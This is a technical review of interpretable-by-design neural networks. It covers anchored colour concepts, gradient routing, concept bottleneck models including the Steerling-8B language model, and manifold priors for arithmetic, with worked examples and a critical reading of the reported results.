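Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 networks for each of two main designs. The "anchored" design has four latent dimensions, an anchor for red on the first axis, and a subspace term that draws vivid colours to the first two axes. The "isolated" design has five dimensions and larger encoders and decoders. It drops the subspace term and adds both repelling terms to keep other colours off red's axis and away from the direction opposite red.

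They removed red in two ways. Suppression edits the embedding while the network runs. Weight ablation permanently zeroes the encoder weights that produce the first coordinate and the decoder weights that take it as input. The table shows how much the mean squared error rose in the network they selected from each design.

| Colour | Anchored: suppression | Anchored: ablation | Isolated: suppression | Isolated: ablation |
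|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both methods removed red without harming most other colours. Before running them, one can estimate how large the error for red should be.

If pure red sits exactly on its anchor, then ẑ = v, and projecting out v leaves a vector of zeros. The decoder then receives no information about the colour, so its output depends only on its biases. If those produce middle grey, each channel is off by 0.5 and the expected error is 1/4.

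The anchored network's measured error was 0.284. Fraser and Wielopolski describe this as approaching a theoretical bound, but 1/4 can't be an upper bound because 0.284 exceeds it. An error of 1/4 is what to expect if the decoder's default colour is middle grey, and a lighter grey of 0.58 would give 0.284. The isolated network's 0.21 is too low for any grey, since the lowest error a grey can have against pure red is 0.22. Either that decoder's default was not grey or red did not sit exactly on the anchor.

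The prediction for ablation is different because ablation happens before normalisation. Suppose the encoder produces (5, 0.03, −0.04, 0, 0) for red. Deleting the first coordinate leaves a vector of length 0.05, which normalisation scales up to (0, 0.6, −0.8, 0, 0). The decoder then returns whatever colour lies in that direction. If this colour is random, with each channel uniform between 0 and 1, the average of (1 − r)² is 1/3, and so are the averages of g² and b². The expected error is therefore 1/3, close to the measured 0.343. This too is an average that depends on an assumption. In any one network, ablated red decodes to one particular colour, so the error could be much smaller or larger.

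Manifund presents anchoring as a method that lets researchers use the geometry to bound side effects before they intervene. The geometry determines how far suppression moves an embedding (|ẑ·v|), so a colour perpendicular to the anchor does not move. For other colours, the change in output depends on the decoder. If the decoder is roughly linear, the squared error grows with the square of the alignment, so a colour half as aligned with the anchor as red should have a quarter of red's squared error.

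The results followed this pattern. In the selected anchored network, the square of a colour's similarity to red accounted for 99% of the variation in error after suppression (R² = 0.99). For ablation, the cube of the similarity fitted best (R² = 0.98 in the selected isolated network). Fraser and Wielopolski suggested renormalisation as the cause of the cubic relationship only after observing it, so the cubic fit is weaker evidence of predictability than the square.

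A steering edit can also keep an embedding at length 1 by rotating it away from the anchor until their cosine is no higher than a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.5, red moves to a position 60 degrees from its anchor, where the decoder returns a neighbouring colour.

### Why deleting red also deleted cyan

Cyan is red's opposite, and in the anchored network it lay on the negative side of red's axis. The anchor term did not prevent this, because it applied only to examples labelled red. Ablation removes the whole axis, so it destroyed both colours.

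Suppression spared cyan because it acted only when ẑ·v was positive. The formula in the main text would remove the component along v whatever its sign, and would have turned cyan grey too. An appendix gives the one-sided version, which matches the results for cyan. *Experiment 2.8*, from the project's published notebooks, also contrasts one-sided suppression with deleting an entire dimension.

Keeping cyan away from the opposite side of the axis was harder than expected. In *Experiment 2.9*, an anti-anchor term kept colours away from the direction opposite red, but ablation then removed far more than red. The suspected cause was too many constraints for so small a network, possibly because the latent space had too few dimensions. Colours vary in three ways, and a sphere in four dimensions has three degrees of freedom, just enough to represent them. But if every colour unlike red must stay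 off the first axis, those colours are confined to a sphere in the other three dimensions, which has only two degrees of freedom. A fifth latent dimension restores the third. Adding it, along with extra layers in the encoder and decoder, made clean deletion possible, and cyan's error after ablation fell from 0.34 to zero.

### Variation between runs

The headline results come from networks that Fraser and Wielopolski selected from sets of 60 runs. From each set, they kept the runs that no other run beat overall on selectivity (the R² between error and similarity to red), reconstruction loss and conformity to the intended layout. This left 4 anchored and 22 isolated networks, from which they chose the most selective.

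Across all 60 runs, the R² for suppression was 0.95 ± 0.02, so the selection of a network made little difference. For ablation in the isolated design, R² was 0.86 ± 0.15, compared with 0.98 in the chosen network. Someone who trained a single isolated network could easily get a much less precise deletion. The likely cause is renormalisation, which maps red to a different colour in each network. Manifund reports that Fraser later solved this by specifying a target for the deleted concept.

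The vivid-colour subspace was not essential. With only red anchored, suppression raised red's error by 0.23 and left the errors for the other listed colours unchanged. Ablation again harmed both red (0.33) and cyan (0.25).

### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, had already localised concepts during training by a different mechanism. In ordinary training, the network computes a gradient for each example, which gives the direction in which to change every weight to lower the loss. Gradient routing multiplies parts of this gradient by a mask that depends on the example. If the mask has the value mₖ at coordinate k of the encoding z, the gradient for an encoder weight w becomes

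Σₖ mₖ × (∂L/∂zₖ) × (∂zₖ/∂w)

A mask of 1 leaves the update unchanged, and a mask of 0 stops the example from changing any weight through that coordinate. The masks don't affect the network's output for the example.

Cloud and colleagues tested this on an autoencoder for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The encoder compressed each 28 × 28 pixel image into 32 numbers. For digits 0–4, they let gradients pass only through the top 16 numbers, and for digits 5–9, only through the bottom 16. A single decoder rebuilt every digit from all 32. Both halves shared the encoder's earlier layers, so gradients from every digit updated those layers.

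To find out what each half contained, they trained an extra decoder, called a certificate, to rebuild all ten digits from that half alone. This training did not affect the encoding. If a certificate fails on a digit that the full decoder can rebuild, the information about that digit must be mostly in the other half.

Two penalties accompanied the routing. An L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values in the encoding, discouraged the network from keeping unneeded information. A penalty on correlations between the halves had a smaller effect. The table gives the average error per pixel for the certificate on the bottom half, over 20 runs.

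| Training | Digits 0–4 | Digits 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing with both penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing with the L1 penalty only | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Routing without penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Routing without penalties, separate decoder for each group | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Both penalties, no routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.09 |

With routing and both penalties, the bottom half held enough information to reconstruct digits 5–9 accurately, while the certificate produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Neither routing nor the penalties alone achieved this split.

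Routing needs the L1 penalty because digits share strokes. Cloud and colleagues trained an ordinary autoencoder only on 5–9, without penalties, and its encoding could still be used to reconstruct 0–4 accurately, with an error of 0.08. Preventing an example from updating part of a network therefore doesn't keep that part from representing it. Adding an L1 penalty to this autoencoder raised that error to 0.27, so much of the separation comes from the penalty. Routing makes this separation possible within a single network that handles all ten digits.

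The method also worked, though less cleanly, when digits 0–4 could update both halves. With a stronger L1 penalty on the bottom half, that half's certificate had an error of 0.23 on digits 0–4 and 0.13 on digits 5–9.

Cloud and colleagues call the separation of digits "unnatural" and say it needed a specific setup and heavy regularisation. With other settings, the errors still differed between the groups, but the contrast between the rebuilt images was less striking. They also succeeded in splitting an image classifier's encoding by class, but accuracy fell significantly, and brief checks suggested that routing was the cause.

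### Anchoring and routing compared

Anchoring changes the loss so that the model embeds labelled examples at a chosen position, but those examples can update any weight. Gradient routing limits labelled examples to updating a chosen part of the network, but does not specify which direction there will represent them. A designer therefore knows which vector to project out after anchoring, and which block of the network to switch off after routing.

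In both methods, assigning a concept to a place was easier than keeping other concepts out of it. Anchoring alone let cyan share red's axis, and routing alone did not separate the two groups of digits. Anchoring also needed repelling terms, and routing needed an L1 penalty, both applied across the whole training set.

Imperfect labels are less of a problem for routing if what Cloud and colleagues call absorption occurs. Routed examples first build useful features in the chosen region. Those features then help with similar unlabelled examples, which leaves less error to train the same features elsewhere. This resembles the attraction that Fraser expects around an anchor, but it works through prediction errors instead of distances. Cloud and colleagues propose absorption mainly to explain results from language models and reinforcement learning.

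The certificates also provide a stricter test of removal than the colour experiments did. In those experiments, the original decoder could no longer rebuild red after ablation, but a new decoder trained on the remaining coordinates might recover it. Fraser and Wielopolski acknowledge that ablation may leave traces. An unusually small embedding before normalisation, like the remainder of length 0.05 in the example above, could reveal that an input belonged to the deleted concept. They leave open whether an attacker could exploit this.

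### Concepts that are not single directions

Many concepts, such as hue, do not fit on one direction. Hues form a ring, and a single axis can't represent a ring without placing different hues at the same point. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* acknowledges this limitation and suggests that a designer can reserve a subspace instead.

Fraser and Wielopolski tested this by pulling vivid colours towards the first two of four latent axes, without an anchor for red. Training arranged the hues in a circle in the plane of those two axes. Deleting both axes removed the network's ability to represent hue but not brightness. The error rose by 0.33 for red, 0.31 for cyan, 0.19 for purple and 0.16 for lime, and did not change for black, grey and white.

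In this test, the designers knew that hue needs two dimensions. For a concept of unknown shape, *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* suggests reserving more axes than it is likely to need and letting training determine how many the network uses. Researchers would then have a smaller region to search, even if they didn't know the concept's exact position. The summary calls this option speculative. Extra axes would also add to the problem seen with cyan. If the network stores other information on them, deletion removes it along with the concept, and if the repelling terms keep them empty, the network loses capacity for other information.

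## Passing predictions through named concepts

Anchoring and gradient routing give a few concepts a fixed place and leave the rest of the network unconstrained. In a concept bottleneck, the designer names many concepts in advance and makes the network compute its output from them.

### The case for a compulsory route

An explanation found after training can accurately describe an embedding and still have nothing to do with the model's output. One common tool, the probe, is a small classifier that learns to detect a concept in a trained network's embeddings. A probe might show that a language model's embeddings distinguish British from American spelling, but the model may not use that distinction when it answers a chemistry question. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* raises the same objection to sparse autoencoders. The features these autoencoders learn can reconstruct an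 embedding without being the units the model computes with, and different random seeds produce different features.

If the output depends only on the values of named concepts, those values are both the explanation and part of the computation. Anyone can then work out what changing a value will do before trying it, but only if the names describe what the values encode and the named concepts account for most of each prediction.

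### Correcting a concept by hand

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020, for classification. One function maps the input x to a list of concept values c, and a second, simple function maps c to the answer y:

x → c → y

Training needs labels for the concepts as well as the answers, with a loss for each.

Suppose a bird classifier scores "cardinal" as 3 × red plumage + crest, and "sparrow" as 3 × brown plumage. If it mistakes a cardinal's red feathers for brown in poor light, a user who sees the concept values can correct them.

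| | Red plumage | Brown plumage | Crest | Cardinal score | Sparrow score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's values | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Corrected values | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The correction changes the answer because nothing else feeds into the scores. Changing a probe's reading in an ordinary network would have no effect.

The classifier cannot tell apart two species that share all three values. This problem is worse for models that generate text or images, since no list of concepts covers everything in a sentence or image. In 2024, researchers therefore added a second channel of unlabeled "unknown" concepts to generative bottleneck models to capture what the named ones miss. An extra loss term encouraged the unknown embeddings to be perpendicular to the known ones.

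### Steerling-8B and its concept library

Guide Labs applied this design to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The company released the weights in February 2026 and a technical report in June. In August, *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) called Steerling-8B the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It generates text by filling in blocks of 64 masked tokens, whereas most language models predict one token at a time. Guide Labs chose this design partly because concepts usually span several tokens.

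No suitable list of concepts existed, so the company built one from samples of web pages, academic writing, mathematics and code.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Split 6.6 million documents into short chunks | 44 million chunks |
| Have a language model tag each chunk freely | about 14 million different tags |
| Group the tags by similarity of meaning | 80,000 clusters |
| Discard incoherent clusters | about 63,000 clusters |
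| Name the clusters and merge near-duplicates | about 33,600 concepts |
| Add short lists for tone, demographic references and alignment | 33,732 concepts |

A smaller model then learned to assign these concepts to text and labelled about 11 billion chunks. A language model rated a sample of these labels for relevance from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.94, where 3 means "moderately present" and 2 means a minimal connection. The concept names did well in a blind test with human raters, but the assigned concepts matched individual chunks less closely.

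The library also limits what an explanation can include. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts, and only 8 of the 33,732 labels concern alignment. Most concepts describe a text's topic, so they are better suited to showing that an answer drew on contract law than to showing how the model reasoned.

### Splitting an output score

For each token, Steerling-8B's transformer produces an embedding h of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model multiplies h by a final matrix W, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Steerling-8B first writes the embedding as a sum:

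h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The known part is k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ, where Kᵢ is a learned embedding for named concept i and kᵢ is its activation, a value between 0 and 1 that a small network computes from h. The unknown part û has the same form but uses 101,196 unlabeled concepts. The residual is ε = h − k̂ − û. The final model uses only the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active unknown ones at each token.

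Because the last step is linear, the score of a token y splits exactly:

score(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Here W_y is the row of W for that token. In an invented example, the embedding is h = (3, 1.5) and the candidate token "void" has W_y = (1, 2), so the token's score is 3 × 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 6.

| Part | Activation | Embedding | Activation × embedding | Contribution to "void" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
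| Known: contract law | 0.9 | (2, 1) | (1.8, 0.9) | 3.6 |
| Known: formal tone | 0.5 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | 1.0 |
| One unknown concept | 0.8 | (1, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.4) | 1.6 |
| Residual | | | (0.4, −0.3) | −0.2 |
| Total | | | (3, 1.5) | 6.0 |

Setting "contract law" to zero while holding the other parts fixed lowers the score for "void" to exactly 2.4. The probability of "void" also depends on how the edit changes the scores of other tokens, which can be calculated the same way.

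*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that this design avoids superposition because each concept has its own embedding. But 33,732 embeddings cannot all be perpendicular in 4,096 dimensions. The overlap doesn't affect the arithmetic above, since a separate network computes the activations without projecting onto the embeddings. It can still affect edits, because two concepts with similar embeddings raise the scores of the same tokens, and suppressing one leaves the other's contribution in place.

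### The four losses

Guide Labs trained the transformer and the concept layer together on four equally weighted losses. The language-modelling loss measures how well the model predicts masked tokens from h̄.

The concept loss compares activations with labels. A label says only that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, so the loss combines the activations of the chunk's masked tokens into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

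k_chunk = 1 − Π(1 − k_t)

For three tokens with activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The loss falls as this value approaches 1 for a labelled concept and 0 for any other. The loss therefore penalizes the model for detecting a concept that is present but unlabelled.

The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to capture the part of h that the known concepts don't. It computes what k̂ would be if the activations matched the labels exactly, subtracts this from h, and penalises the squared distance between û and the result.

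The independence loss discourages the unknown concepts from repeating the known ones. It sums the squared covariances between the coordinates of k̂ and those of û, so it detects only linear relationships. If an unknown coordinate rose as a known one moved away from its average in either direction, the two could have zero covariance even though one fully determined the other.

### Withdrawing the true labels

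Early in training, the predicted activations are unreliable. The language-modelling loss can also cause leakage, where an activation carries useful information that its name doesn't cover. Koh and colleagues dealt with this by training the two stages separately and always giving the second stage the true concept labels.

A language model trained only that way would be unprepared for use, when it has no true labels. Guide Labs therefore withdrew the labels gradually. At first the model always used them in place of its own activations. The probability of using them fell to 0.5 by the middle of the 1.2-trillion-token pretraining run, then to zero during a further 150 billion tokens of mid-training.

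In a smaller test model, letting the probability fall to zero during pretraining left the language-modelling results unchanged but made the concepts less recognisable. Guide Labs measured this by having a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how well the tokens each concept promotes match its name. This score, called known concept alignment, rose to about 3.7 when the probability stayed at 0.5 but stalled near 2.6 when it went to zero.

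The unknown concepts have no true labels, so training used the target from the reconstruction loss instead. In the last third of pretraining, as the model relied more on its own predictions and saw more heavily masked text, the dependence between the known and unknown parts rose sharply. Mid-training, with lighter masking and a revised independence loss, reduced this dependence from 1.91 to 1.55, still well above its level early in pretraining.

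### What the residual lets through

Steerling-8B is not a strict bottleneck because it includes a residual, ε. The residual is defined as h − k̂ − û, so the three parts always add up to h. If nobody edits the concepts, the final matrix receives the same embedding as it would without a concept layer.

Suppose the embedding for "formal tone" in the invented example were (1, −1) instead of (0, 1). Its contribution would change from 1.0 to −0.5 and the residual's from −0.2 to 1.3, but the score would still be 6. The split is exact for any set of concept embeddings, so its exactness is not evidence that the concepts are the right ones.

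Only training connects the concepts to the prediction. The true labels help make this connection, and so does dropout on the residual, which randomly sets some of it to zero (at a rate of 10% in pretraining and 30% in mid-training). The language-modelling loss then falls only if the concepts make up for what dropout removes.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier version of the design that had no residual. The model's final matrix received only k̂ + û, so every prediction had to pass through concepts. Guide Labs later compared the two versions in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Without the residual, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, levelled off at about 0.31, against 0.36 with it, and validation loss was higher throughout. The company kept the residual.

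The trained model seems to depend less on the residual. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual after training had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The two results are compatible because dropout had trained the model to work with part of the residual missing. They also suggest why the final design loses little performance. A strict bottleneck noticeably reduced performance, and Steerling-8B avoids much of that loss by letting information bypass the concepts.

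### How much the named concepts contribute

Guide Labs measures the role of concepts by adding up the sizes of the three contributions to a score and taking the share that does not come from the residual:

concept contribution = (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

After mid-training, the average for Steerling-8B was 0.876, counting known and unknown concepts together. In the invented example, the known concepts contribute 4.6, the unknown one 1.6 and the residual −0.2, so the measure is 6.2/6.4 = 0.97, of which the known concepts supply 0.72. If the known and unknown contributions were swapped, the measure would still be 0.97, but the known concepts would supply only 0.25.

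*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives only the combined value, so the known share could be anywhere from almost zero to almost 0.876. The unknown side can change the result considerably, as one of the paper's tests shows. Steerling-8B builds all its unknown embeddings from 256 shared directions to save memory. Removing this restriction in a smaller model raised the concept contribution from about 0.80 to 0.90 without changing how well the known concepts matched their names.

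The measure can also be high when the residual determines the outcome. If the known part contributes 10, the unknown part −10 and the residual 1, the first two cancel and the whole score comes from the residual. The concept contribution is still 20/21, or 0.95.

People can often work out what an unknown concept represents, but only after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists the tokens that each unknown concept promotes most. Some of these concepts represent British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, or typing errors. On a coherence score computed from the model's representations, unknown concepts mostly scored between 0.20 and 0.30 and known ones between 0.35 and 0.45, with substantial overlap. Naming concepts this way is post hoc, like the methods the bottleneck was meant to replace, although the directions being named are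 the model's own parameters. If a prediction relies mainly on unknown concepts, its explanation is no better than names assigned after training.

### The scaling study

Guide Labs also tested whether the penalty for adding the concept layer grows with model size. It trained autoregressive models, which predict the next token, and diffusion models, each with and without the concept layer. All were transformers, ranging from about 10 million to 5 billion parameters.

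For each of four compute budgets per family, the researchers trained several model sizes and estimated which size had the lowest loss. They then fitted two power laws, in which the best number of parameters grows as C^a and the lowest loss changes as C^b, where C is the training compute. A separate fit estimated the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data:

loss = floor + A/(parameters)^α + B/(tokens)^β

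| Family | Exponent a for model size | Exponent b for loss | Estimated floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.528 | −0.060 | 1.86 |
| Autoregressive with concepts | 0.621 | −0.070 | 1.19 |
| Diffusion | 0.632 | −0.053 | 2.66 |
| Diffusion with concepts | 0.686 | −0.072 | 1.94 |

Ismail and colleagues had earlier called interpretability a "fixed tax" because the loss curves with and without concepts were nearly parallel. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* instead describes a small, fixed shift in the exponents. A constant percentage penalty would leave the exponent for loss unchanged, but the fitted exponents imply that the concept models catch up as compute increases. With each tenfold increase, their loss relative to that of the ordinary models falls by about 2% in the autoregressive family and 4% in the diffusion family.

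The concept models' loss curves likely look steeper because every model used the same concept library whatever its size, an explanation Guide Labs acknowledges. The concept layer accounts for 89% of all parameters in the smallest model but only about 4% in the 8-billion-parameter model, which puts the small concept models at a disadvantage. Taken literally, the curves imply that concept models would eventually overtake ordinary ones. The estimated floors imply the same, but it would be surprising if adding constraints lowered the best achievable loss by 0.7 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of the loss). The floors are also very uncertain. For diffusion models with concepts, the 90% interval runs from about 0.14 to 2.47.

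The largest target compute budget in the study was 17 times the smallest for the ordinary models and 31 times for the concept models, although Guide Labs describes the study as spanning three orders of magnitude. The two sets of budgets overlap over roughly one order of magnitude. Steerling-8B used about 250 times the largest of these budgets, and Guide Labs trained no ordinary model of the same size. The estimated penalty for using the concept layer at 8 billion parameters is therefore an extrapolation.

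Guide Labs checked how well the small concept models predicted the loss of the large one. The formula with a floor predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the measured loss was 2.72. The error of 0.11 nats means the model gave the correct tokens about 10% less probability, on a geometric average, than predicted. A simple power law predicted 2.25 and missed by 0.47. The result shows that developers can forecast the loss of such a model fairly well. It is little evidence of how much the concepts increase the loss, because a large but regular penalty could be just as predictable.

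### How the interpretability measures change with scale

All four interpretability measures improved with compute in both families. The table compares Steerling-8B with two forecasts from the small diffusion models, one based only on total compute and the other on model size and training tokens separately.

| Measure | Better direction | Forecast from compute | Forecast from size and tokens | Steerling-8B |
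|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Dependence between known and unknown parts | lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment (1–5) | higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

The dependence result was better than the forecast from compute, but two and a half times as high as the forecast from model size and tokens. Guide Labs presents the result as better than predicted, although the forecast from size and tokens fitted the small models better, explaining 94% of the variation against 75% for the forecast from compute.

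The concept loss is hard to interpret because it averages over 33,732 concepts, nearly all absent from any given chunk. In a test on held-out text, the labelling model assigned about eight concepts to each chunk. If that is typical, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability of 8 in 33,732 would have a loss of about 0.0023, close to Steerling-8B's. Guide Labs gives better evidence of detection in its announcement, where it reports an AUC of 96.2% for known concepts, meaning that a text containing a concept ranks above one without it about 96% of the time.

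Some improvement with scale is also unsurprising, because concept loss and dependence are training losses, and the reconstruction loss and residual dropout encourage a high concept contribution. Known concept alignment is more informative, because no pretraining loss specified which tokens a concept should promote. The match between the tokens each concept promoted and its name improved mainly with more training text, while concept loss and dependence were lower in larger models, so a fixed compute budget cannot optimise all four measures at once.

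### Benchmark results

Guide Labs compared the base model with other open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The average covers seven tests of common sense, knowledge, science and mathematics, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

| Model | Average (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 |
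| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 |

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of its peers on average. Steerling-8B beat LLaMA2 and DeepSeek by 2 to 3 points but trailed the other four models by 8 to 16. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests, it averaged 33.6% on a different set of six tests, compared with 27.9% for LLaMA2, 37.4% for DeepSeek and between 51.7% and 55.4% for the three others tested.

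These results show that a model with a concept layer can be useful, but they don't isolate the layer's effect on performance, because the models differ in training data and compute as well as architecture. Some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses had causes unrelated to concepts. Its pretraining data contained little mathematics or code, and an overly aggressive masking schedule lowered its MMLU score from the middle of pretraining onwards. Mid-training raised that score from 29.8% to 46.4%, and the model's score on grade-school maths problems from 14.0% to 44.4%.

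### The computation before the concepts

The exact split begins only after 32 transformer layers have produced h. In the invented example, the split shows that "contract law" added 3.6 to the score of "void", but not why the model activated that concept or whether it had understood the contract. The layers that determine which concepts activate are as opaque as those in any other language model. Guide Labs acknowledges this and says its guarantee covers specific questions, not every part of the network.

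A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The objection is too strong for edits, because changing an activation while holding everything else fixed changes the score by a known amount. It has more force when nobody edits the model, because the transformer could reach a decision by some unlabelled route. The concept layer would then divide the resulting embedding into contributions that add up correctly but don't describe the reason for the decision.

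The guarantee for edits also covers only a single prediction. If suppressing "contract law" makes the model write a different word, that word becomes part of the input for later predictions, and the transformer computes new concept values that can't be predicted from the original split. Guide Labs' steering method adds concept directions at earlier layers as well, so its effects pass through more nonlinear computation before reaching the scores.

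Ismail and colleagues also estimate which words in the prompt activated a concept. They move each word's embedding in small steps from that of a masked token to its actual value and add up the changes in the concept's activation. This could show that "contract" and "signature" activated "contract law", but it only gives each word a score and doesn't show how the model combined the words.

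## Arranging concepts in meaningful shapes

A library of named concepts doesn't record how the concepts relate to one another. A model like Steerling-8B could have one embedding for "Monday" and another for "Tuesday", but nothing in the design would put Monday closer to Tuesday than to Friday. Yet weekdays form a cycle, numbers have a size and digits that repeat, and categories of animals form a tree. Some researchers think these relations matter as much as separating concepts, and want the latent space to represent them as circles, helices and trees. A concept manifold is a curve or surface on which the values of one concept lie.

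### What a shape adds to separation

As with the months, giving each day of the week its own perpendicular direction would erase the order of the days. It would also take seven dimensions, whereas a circle needs only two. Rotating by a seventh of a turn, about 51 degrees, moves any day on the circle to the next, including Sunday to Monday. A person could read off how far apart two days are and edit an embedding by moving it along the circle. Some researchers have begun to make similar edits along curves they found in trained models.

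Hawley and Tackett (2024), in *Operational Latent Spaces*, built a toy version of this for music, where notes and keys repeat in cycles. They started with points zᵢ on a line and trained a network to rearrange them. At the same time, they learned a transformation T that sends each point to the next and the last back to the first, using the loss (T(zᵢ) − zᵢ₊₁)². When T was a freely learned matrix, the points stretched out along a line in every attempt, even though a matrix that solves the problem exists. When T could only shift, scale and rotate the points within one plane, they formed a ring. Training can therefore fail to find even a simple shape unless the transformation is restricted.

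Large networks often learn such shapes. Prieto and colleagues' word autoencoders arranged the months in a circle without being explicitly trained to. But the shape may form long before the network can use it. In *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026) tracked both developments in OLMo-2-7B, an open language model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. The geometry of numbers and months reached half its final strength by 21 billion tokens. The ability to step through them, as in "three months after March", reached half its final strength only after 84 billion or 630 billion tokens, depending on the concept. Hong and colleagues therefore asked whether supplying the shape during training would help a model learn the task sooner.

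### The helix coordinates of 37

Their method, the manifold prior, is a loss term that draws each value of a concept towards its own point on a target shape. For numbers, the main target is a helix that other researchers had found in trained language models. It gives a number x a position on several circles, plus one coordinate for its size:

F(x) = [cos(2πx/T), sin(2πx/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100; x/100]

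T is the period of a circle, the amount by which x must grow to complete one turn. On the circle with period 10, 37 is three full turns plus seven tenths of another. Its angle is 0.7 × 360 = 252 degrees, so its coordinates are cos 252° = −0.31 and sin 252° = −0.95. The sine for period 2 is zero for every whole number, so Hong and colleagues omit it, leaving eight coordinates.

| Coordinates | 37 | 38 | 47 |
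|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Period 5 | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.81, −0.59) | (−0.81, 0.59) |
| Period 10 | (−0.31, −0.95) | (0.31, −0.95) | (−0.31, −0.95) |
| Period 100 | (−0.68, 0.73) | (−0.73, 0.68) | (−0.98, 0.19) |
| Size | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

The numbers 37 and 47 end in the same digit, so their first five coordinates are identical. 37 and 38 are close in size, so their last three coordinates are similar. Hong and colleagues standardise each coordinate before using the target, so that across all the numbers it has an average of zero and the same spread as the others. For numbers up to 999, they add a circle with period 1,000 and divide the size by 1,000 instead.

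These coordinates suit addition because adding a given amount always changes them in the same way. Adding 10 to any number leaves its position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 unchanged, moves it 36 degrees around the circle with period 100, and raises the size coordinate by 0.1.

### Matching a shape with linear CKA

The loss has to compare eight target coordinates with embeddings that have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Hong and colleagues first tried fitting a linear map from the embeddings to the target and penalising its errors. This did not constrain the shape, because with only 90 numbers in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear map can produce any target, even one that assigns points to numbers at random.

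They switched to linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the relations among items. Subtract the average embedding from every item, then take the dot product of every pair of items and put the results in a table. Make a second table from the target coordinates in the same way. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, treated as two long lists of numbers:

CKA(H, F) = ⟨K_H, K_F⟩ / (‖K_H‖ ‖K_F‖)

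H holds the embeddings, F holds the target coordinates, and K_H and K_F are their tables of dot products. The loss term is 1 − CKA, averaged over the chosen layers and multiplied by a weight λ.

The four seasons make a small example. Suppose the target places them in order at the quarter points of a circle.

| Arrangement of the embeddings | CKA with the target | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Circle in the right order, of any size | 1 | 0 |
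| Evenly spaced line from spring to winter | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Circle with summer and autumn swapped | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The swapped circle has a perfect outline but scores worse than the line, because CKA depends on which season is at which point.

CKA stays the same when the whole arrangement moves, rotates, or scales uniformly, so the prior fixes the shape but not its position, orientation, or size in the latent space. The same freedom made the two colour networks equally good, and it means that no single coordinate gains a meaning. After training with a manifold prior, someone who wants to edit a number must first find the helix, which a designer who used an anchor would not have to do.

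### Faster learning of addition

Hong and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on 300 million tokens of web text. Each training sequence ended with one addition problem using numbers up to 999, so arithmetic made up 2% of the tokens. They measured accuracy on problems that never occurred in training and averaged it over the whole run, so a model scored higher if it learned early as well as if it finished with high accuracy. They ran each version eight times, using the learning rate that worked best for it.

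| Parameters | Without the prior | With the helix prior |
|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 18.4% | 69.9% |
| 190 million | 29.1% | 78.5% |
| 505 million | 24.4% | 77.4% |

At every size, the worst run with the prior beat the best run without it. The advantage shrank with longer training. After four times as many tokens, all the 53-million-parameter models without the prior had also reached 90% at some point, and the difference in average accuracy had fallen to 16.5 points.

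A control tested whether the shape itself was responsible by assigning the same helix points to the wrong numbers. At 53 million parameters, this shuffled helix lowered average accuracy by 1.8 points, while the correct helix raised it by 62.0 at the same learning rate. When arithmetic made up 7% of the tokens, the shuffled helix lowered accuracy by 23.6 points. The control shows that the correct assignment matters, but it can't show how much a generic regulariser would help because it imposes a wrong shape rather than a neutral one.

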